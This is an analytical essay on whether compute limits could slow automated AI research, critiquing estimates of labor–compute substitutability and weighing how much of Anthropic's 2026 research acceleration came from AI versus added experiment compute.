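A Cobb–Douglas function assumes that labor and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree. Economists measure how easily one replaces the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 for Cobb–Douglas. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use 2% more compute per employee. If σ is 0, the company needs labor and compute in a fixed ratio regardless of price.

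Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that σ determines which condition applies when AI replaces all the labor and compute is fixed. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Progress accelerates if |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | labor's weight × r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | β < 0, so improvements get easier to find over time |

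They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could also produce ever faster progress.

These conditions describe the long run, and a compute bottleneck can take time to slow progress. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold before compute held it back. That figure is consistent with equal weights on labor and compute. With the same σ but a weight of two thirds on compute, the limit would be about 8-fold, and with equal weights but σ of 0.5, it would be only 2-fold. A σ slightly below 1 therefore still allows a large burst of progress before compute limits it.

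#### The data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. (Those years add up to 25 observations, but the main regressions have 27.)

Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, and include all employees. Training compute for each company is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for the models it released that year. If a company released no major model, the previous year's figure is repeated.

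The wage data are uneven. For DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, the average wage is total staff costs from the company's accounts divided by headcount. For other years and companies, the wage estimates use job advertisements and salary websites, and assume that salary made up 40% of total pay. The price of compute is the cloud rental price per operation for the chips each company was probably using.

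No data series existed for research compute, so they estimated it as a third of training compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on "research" compute as on "training" compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They call research compute the coarsest of their variables.

The ratio of one third is also far below what estimates for whole R&D budgets imply. OpenAI's "training" spending included much more than the final runs of released models, but the training series counts only those runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs in 2024. If that is the right comparison, the research series is too low by a factor of almost 30 for that year. This error would affect the estimate of σ only if the factor changed over time.

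#### Two models, opposite answers

In the baseline model, research input depends on labor and the amount of research compute. In the frontier-experiments model, it depends on labor and the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run, which is research compute divided by the size of its training runs. This model adjusts for the size of training runs because a test that was informative for GPT-2 may be too small to be informative for GPT-4.

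The baseline model gives an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means that each can easily replace the other. The frontier-experiments model gives σ = −0.10 (standard error 0.18). An elasticity below zero is impossible in the model, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

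The same data can produce both, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that over several years the price per operation falls tenfold, wages stay the same, staff grows tenfold, and training runs and research compute each grow a thousandfold.

In the baseline model, labor has become ten times as expensive relative to compute, and compute per employee has risen a hundredfold. That rise is more than proportional to the price change, so σ is 2. In the frontier-experiments model, each experiment is a thousand times larger and costs a hundred times as much. The company runs the same number of experiments as before, which is a tenth as many per employee. That drop is less than proportional to the rise in cost, so σ is 0.5.

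The assumed ratio between research and training compute matters a great deal in this history. The table changes only that ratio.

| Research compute relative to training compute | σ, baseline model | σ, frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rises tenfold | 3 | 0 |
| Falls tenfold | 1 | 1 |

A tenfold change is plausible. Between the early OLMo models and Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's ratio of development to final training rose from about 0.5 to 4.6, although the two figures use different units. If the ratio rose similarly at frontier companies, the two models' results would differ even more than they already do, but if it fell enough, the results would match.

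The constant ratio is an even bigger problem for the actual regression for frontier experiments. That regression holds training compute fixed, and the research series is training compute divided by three, so research compute drops out. The regression then tests only whether companies with the same training compute employed different numbers of people when relative prices changed. The estimate of −0.10 means that they hardly did, which may be true of hiring but provides no information about experiments.

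Whitfill and Wu admit that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because they in effect assume that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Taken literally, that assumption also conflicts with σ = 0. If researchers and experiments had to be used in a fixed ratio, a company running a constant number of experiments wouldn't have kept hiring.

One argument given for preferring the frontier-experiments model is that if the baseline model were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change σ. That test would make sense with an independent measure of research compute. The measure used here isn't independent, so adding training compute was bound to change the result whichever model is right.

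The robustness checks help less than they seem to. The frontier estimate stays at or near zero after dropping 2024 or using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, but it is −0.77 using only data from 2020 onward. The baseline estimate stays above 1 in most versions but falls to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of compute, which would make labor and compute mild complements instead of substitutes. None of the checks replaces the research series with actual data on experiments.

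So I'd treat the paper as a clear account of why σ matters and how one could estimate it, but give little weight to either of its estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, also calls the findings inconclusive.

### Do experiments have to be near frontier size?

The choice between the two models depends on whether bigger AI models need bigger experiments. Some evidence suggests they do. Small tests can mislead, as Hugging Face found with changes that looked good at small scale. OpenAI also did large derisking runs before GPT-4.5.

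Some improvements are also worth much more in large models than in small ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites work by Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. A researcher who trained only small models might have missed most of the value of the scale-dependent changes.

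But discovering an improvement that works best at large scale doesn't necessarily require a large experiment. If the improvement's advantage grows steadily with model size, scaling-law runs can reveal it. Kimi K2's developers evidently trusted small tests to some extent, since they ran some of their ablations on a far smaller model.

Whitfill and Wu allow for the possibility that researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the frontier run, and so can run a thousand times as many experiments. Their estimate of σ doesn't change as long as the fraction stays at a thousandth, because each experiment still has to grow tenfold when the frontier run does. Small experiments solve the problem only if researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from them. AI systems might also get better at this, but the model doesn't include that improvement.

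A different objection to the compute bottleneck is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Both inputs double, so research input doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for accelerating progress goes back to r > 1.

Whitfill and Wu answer that more efficient algorithms improve the experiments and the frontier run by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Whether this holds depends on what the experiment is for. Suppose a company wants to know whether a method will work in a run that occupies 100,000 chips for three months. Better software makes the model from that run more capable, but a test at a tenth of the size still needs a tenth of the chip-hours. If the company only wants to reproduce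 last year's model for less money, every efficiency gain also reduces the compute the tests need. Companies do both kinds of work, so the right answer is probably between the two positions.

Measuring experiments relative to the frontier also changes the size of the bias from leaving out experiment compute. In the example with staff growing 1.5-fold and experiment compute threefold, suppose frontier runs also grow threefold. The number of near-frontier experiments then stays constant, and all the growth in research input comes from staff. If the Cobb–Douglas function still holds, r is 4.9 and the figure for automating only labor is 0.55 × 4.9, or 2.7. This equals the staff-only estimate, so leaving out experiment compute would not bias that figure.

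If frontier runs grow faster than experiment compute, the number of near-frontier experiments falls and the staff-only estimate becomes too low. This is the only realistic way the bias could reverse. With frontier runs growing 4.5-fold, research input would grow only 4% a year and r would be 27. I take this implausible result as a sign that the number of frontier-sized experiments isn't the whole input either.

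Ho and Whitfill think experiments would be more useful than further analysis of the existing data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much the budget affects their progress, and testing how well improvements found in small runs carry over to large ones. They acknowledge that testing at frontier scale requires an amount of compute that few organizations have. One commenter on a repost of their article doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and would rather study what stops AI from doing the individual tasks involved.

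### Experiment compute in two 2026 models

Tadepalli's model of automated AI research leaves out experiment compute. It counts only the inference compute used to run AI researchers. Tadepalli acknowledges this omission and describes the paper as a theory of how AI labor contributes, not a full account of compute's role.

The model has two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. AI's running efficiency must improve fast enough, and AI must also become able to do more of the research tasks fast enough. Each condition compares a rate of progress with the growth of research input, for which Tadepalli uses staff growth of 0.86. The returns must both exceed 1, and they are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli does not call this share a probability.

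Experiment compute enters only as a sensitivity check. The top of the range for input growth is 1.15, Ho and Whitfill's figure for staff and compute together. Using this value lowers the efficiency returns to 0.80 and the capability returns to about 2.6. But this corrects only the first of the two errors, because AI labor can still stand in for the entire research input. If experiment compute is fixed and has a weight of two thirds, both returns must also be divided by three, giving about 0.27 and 0.86. Neither condition then holds at the central estimates. If the weight is 0.45 and compute grows at Ho and Whitfill's rate of 1.3, the capability condition holds but the efficiency condition still fails.

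Cunningham and colleagues do include experiment compute. They define growth in research input as the average growth of human researchers, experiment compute and inference used for research, weighted by spending. They don't know the weights, but they estimate that staff and experiment compute both roughly triple each year, so the relative weights of those two don't affect the result. Software efficiency also triples each year in their calculation, so r is 1.

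The growth rate used for experiment compute is that of the world's stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3-fold a year. This is a reasonable substitute only if experiments take a constant share of a company's compute and that compute grows at the same rate as the world's stock. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 suggest that neither condition holds exactly.

They also leave out the growth in research inference, reasoning that its share of spending was probably still small. That may already be out of date, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. At that pace, even giving inference an average weight of 5% would raise the growth rate of research input from 1.10 to about 1.5 and lower r to 0.73.

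Holding experiment compute fixed also affects how much Cunningham and colleagues estimate a better AI model adds to research. In their calibration, progress becomes self-sustaining if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raises research output by at least 15%. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain over a period in which the index rose 16 points, or about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes people's productivity, not total research output. If labor has a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute doesn't change, a 9% gain in people's productivity raises total research output by only about 5%.

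## How much of Anthropic's 2026 speed-up came from more compute

In November 2026, the lack of data on experiment compute became central to a dispute about what had sped up Anthropic's progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Three weeks later, Tadepalli argued that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute Anthropic would have put into research. Anthropic hasn't published how much its experiment compute grew.

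### METR's evidence

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute, some of it for unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the same benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gives 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

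The private version of Anthropic's August risk report also supports this. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The 80% is much softer. It is METR's subjective estimate for October 2026, and METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted it, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out. (Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the assessment team.)

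METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which leaves experiment compute as a possible cause. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, METR's only other statement about R&D compute was that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Neither statement rules out rapid growth in experiment compute over the past year.

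Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that would help show how much of the speed-up came from compute, including most of what METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. That check might not have helped much, since experiments and final runs can both count as capabilities work.

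### How 80% becomes 44%

Tadepalli starts from the premise that software progress needs both labor and R&D compute, and uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, published as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

Speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI let everyone at Anthropic work four times as fast and compute stayed the same, software progress would speed up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If R&D compute quadrupled too, progress would be four times as fast.

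The second premise is that when researchers can produce K times as many tests, the company has an incentive to add compute. Each GPU-hour becomes more valuable because there are more good ideas to test. If the price per GPU-hour doesn't rise, the company gains by adding compute until it has K times as much, which restores the original ratio of compute to labor. This step requires only that doubling both inputs doubles progress and that twice as much progress is worth twice as much to the company, so it doesn't depend on the exact weights.

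With both inputs multiplied by K, progress speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln K = 0.55 ln K + 0.45 ln K

So AI gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%, whatever K is. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%:

- AI: 0.55 × 80% = 44%
- Added R&D compute: 0.45 × 80% = 36%
- Other causes: 20%

METR's interviews give the second premise some support. One researcher quoted by Brinsa said staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take a day or two, but with AI's help they now test many more ideas. Another described running many more experiments at the same time, which takes more chips unless the experiments get smaller.

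A third researcher's comment is harder to interpret. It was that ideas and compute are now the only bottlenecks, and code no longer is. Tadepalli's side can read this as evidence that compute matters. But if Anthropic had scaled compute in full proportion to labor, compute should be no scarcer per idea than before. A researcher who finds it newly limiting is describing a company that has added less than K times as much. (Perhaps compute was always limiting, and only the code bottleneck went away.)

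### Greenblatt's weights

Greenblatt chose the weights of 0.55 and 0.45 by judgment rather than deriving them from data, and calls 0.7 and 0.3, or the reverse, "somewhat plausible". AI's share of the acceleration would be 56% if labor's weight were 0.7, and 24% if it were 0.3. So even if Tadepalli is right about the incentive, AI's share falls below half only if labor's weight is below about 0.63.

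Greenblatt also thinks this formula, a Cobb–Douglas function, is closer to the true relationship than one in which a shortage of either input quickly holds back progress. Greenblatt expects the formula to work for increases of up to about 30-fold, but warns that it could be quite wrong beyond that.

According to Barlark, Tadepalli defends the weights by citing Epoch AI's estimates that companies spend more on R&D compute than on staff. If the weights can be inferred from budget shares, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, labor's weight should be below 0.55. Tadepalli considers a 90:10 split in labor's favor implausible. That split would attribute 72% of the acceleration to AI.

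However, labor's weight in the formula could be higher than its share of the budget. A company's budget shows what it thinks an extra employee is worth, while Greenblatt's labor term measures the same employees doing everything faster. The post stresses that this is worth much more than the same increase in headcount.

### How much compute would Anthropic have added?

The assumption of a constant price is almost certainly wrong. To get more compute for experiments, a company has to buy or rent more chips, or take compute away from training runs and customers, and each option gets more expensive the more the company uses it. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term compute in 2026, which suggests it had run out of cheaper options.

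If the marginal cost of compute rises, the company stops adding it sooner, and AI keeps more of the credit. Let m be the factor by which marginal cost rises for each doubling of R&D compute, and let g = log₂ m. With Greenblatt's weights, AI's share of the combined effect of AI and compute is

(0.55 + g) ÷ (1 + g)

| Rise in marginal cost per doubling of compute | AI's share of the combined effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration, if other causes keep 20% |
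|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5-fold | 72% | 57% |
| 2-fold | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 81% | 64% |
| 4-fold | 85% | 68% |

Barlark reports Tadepalli's threshold: the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold per doubling for AI's share to reach 80%. The middle column reproduces this figure, but it applies METR's 80% to AI and compute alone, which leaves nothing for hiring or other causes. If other causes keep their 20%, as in Tadepalli's main calculation, no finite rise in cost brings AI's share back to 80%, so the finding that it is below 80% is fairly robust. The finding that it is below 50% is fragile, because even a 1.5-fold rise per doubling takes it back above half.

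Complementarity has the opposite effect. If labor and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, faster researchers gain little without more tests, so the company will pay more to run them. Barlark reports that AI's share then stays under 75% even if marginal cost quadruples with each doubling.

Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a frontier lab weren't constantly revisiting this decision, and calculates that AI reaches 80% only if Anthropic made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. The arithmetic is the same as before:

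0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.31) ≈ 80%

If AI had made researchers four times as fast, a 31% adjustment (measured in doublings) would mean about 1.5 times as much compute, while a full adjustment would mean four times as much. An increase that small would be a poor response from a company that moved chips freely between projects, but less surprising from one that had to wait for new data centers, had already promised much of its capacity to customers, and learned only gradually how much AI was helping.

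### Two meanings of "due to AI"

If Anthropic's researchers had lost their AI tools in October 2025, they would have had fewer tests ready to run, and Anthropic would have had less reason to add compute. On this causal reading, the compute that Anthropic added because of AI counts as an effect of AI, so AI is credited with both the 44% and the 36%, which brings its total back to METR's 80%.

This result follows from Tadepalli's own second premise, since all the extra compute in the argument was added only because AI made it worth having. Barlark reports that Tadepalli offers something like this as a charitable reading of METR. Compute that Anthropic would have added anyway, for example because it had more revenue, would still not count as an effect of AI.

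The accounting reading instead counts each input's contribution separately, whatever caused that input to grow. It measures how much faster progress would be if AI had improved by the same amount but R&D compute hadn't grown in response.

Greenblatt guesses that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs. (*My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80%.) If training compute grows at its old pace, doubling overall progress therefore requires software progress to be 2.5 times as fast:

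2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2

Suppose AI and added compute are the only causes, and compute responded in full, so K is 2.5. Without the extra compute, software progress would be 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7, times as fast as before, and overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast.

The difference between the causal and accounting readings matters for Anthropic's own safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions. Progress must be twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research "rather than acceleration in compute or other inputs". Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. That looks right on the causal reading, but on the accounting reading a full response in compute would leave Anthropic at 1.4, well short of the required 2. It is unclear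 from Cotra's summary of the policy whether compute added because of AI should be counted with AI or with "other inputs".

Tadepalli also concludes that a large role for compute favors limits on R&D compute, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has proposed. This conclusion depends less on the dispute than it seems to. In Greenblatt's formula, halving R&D compute slows software progress by 27% (0.5^0.45 is 0.73), regardless of what caused the 2026 acceleration. The dispute does affect whether merely holding a company to its earlier growth in compute would undo much of the speed-up.

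### The figure that would narrow the dispute

The most useful data would be Anthropic's experiment compute for each quarter since early 2024, in constant units such as H100-hours. The early quarters matter as much as the recent ones because only growth beyond the earlier trend can explain an acceleration. Anthropic's compute was already growing fast before October 2025, and if ideas get harder to find, the company needed some of that growth just to maintain its old pace.

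Anthropic's total compute spending grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025. Suppose experiment compute followed the same trend, and software progress is now 2.5 times as fast. The table shows what different amounts of growth in the year to October 2026 would imply under Greenblatt's weights. The last column includes any hiring beyond the earlier trend.

| Growth in experiment compute over the year | Compute's share of the software speed-up | Speed-up in labor needed to explain the rest |
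|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (on trend) | 0% | 5.3-fold |
| 6-fold | 20% | 3.8-fold |
| 8-fold | 34% | 3.0-fold |
| 10-fold | 45% | 2.5-fold |

Even on the accounting reading, METR's 80% could be correct if experiment compute grew no more than about sixfold, though sixfold growth would leave no room for other causes. Tadepalli's 36% for compute would be correct only if experiment compute grew just over eightfold.

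The last column matters for forecasts because it shows how much AI is already helping. Cotra assumes that compute grew no faster than before and that labor and compute have similar weights, which implies a labor speed-up of roughly four- to ninefold. Cotra then raises this to perhaps tenfold, because faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster. If compute had kept pace with labor, a two- to threefold labor speed-up would have been enough at the start.

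In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Taken literally, it would count against the idea that compute grew as much as labor, because multiplying both by 12 would make software progress 12 times as fast, far more than METR found. Even with no extra compute, a 12-fold gain in labor would make overall progress almost three times as fast. The polls therefore probably overstate the gain to research as a whole, and they can't be used to estimate how much compute Anthropic added.

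Anthropic's accounts offer a rough substitute for the missing series. Its compute bill grew about fivefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, though the amount of compute it bought grew only 3.7-fold if the short-term half of the latest bill cost twice as much per chip-hour. R&D's share of the bill seems to have risen from about 60% to two thirds. R&D compute would then have grown about 4.1- to 5.5-fold, which would account for at most 16% of the software speed-up. Rising chip rents in 2026 would further lower the growth measured in constant units.

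That is closer to METR's position than to Tadepalli's, but the accounts don't separate experiments from final training runs. If final runs fell from 35% of R&D compute to 5% over the year, the rest of R&D compute would have grown up to eightfold, almost enough for Tadepalli's split. Such a shift is compatible with METR's finding that training compute didn't grow faster and with Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train.
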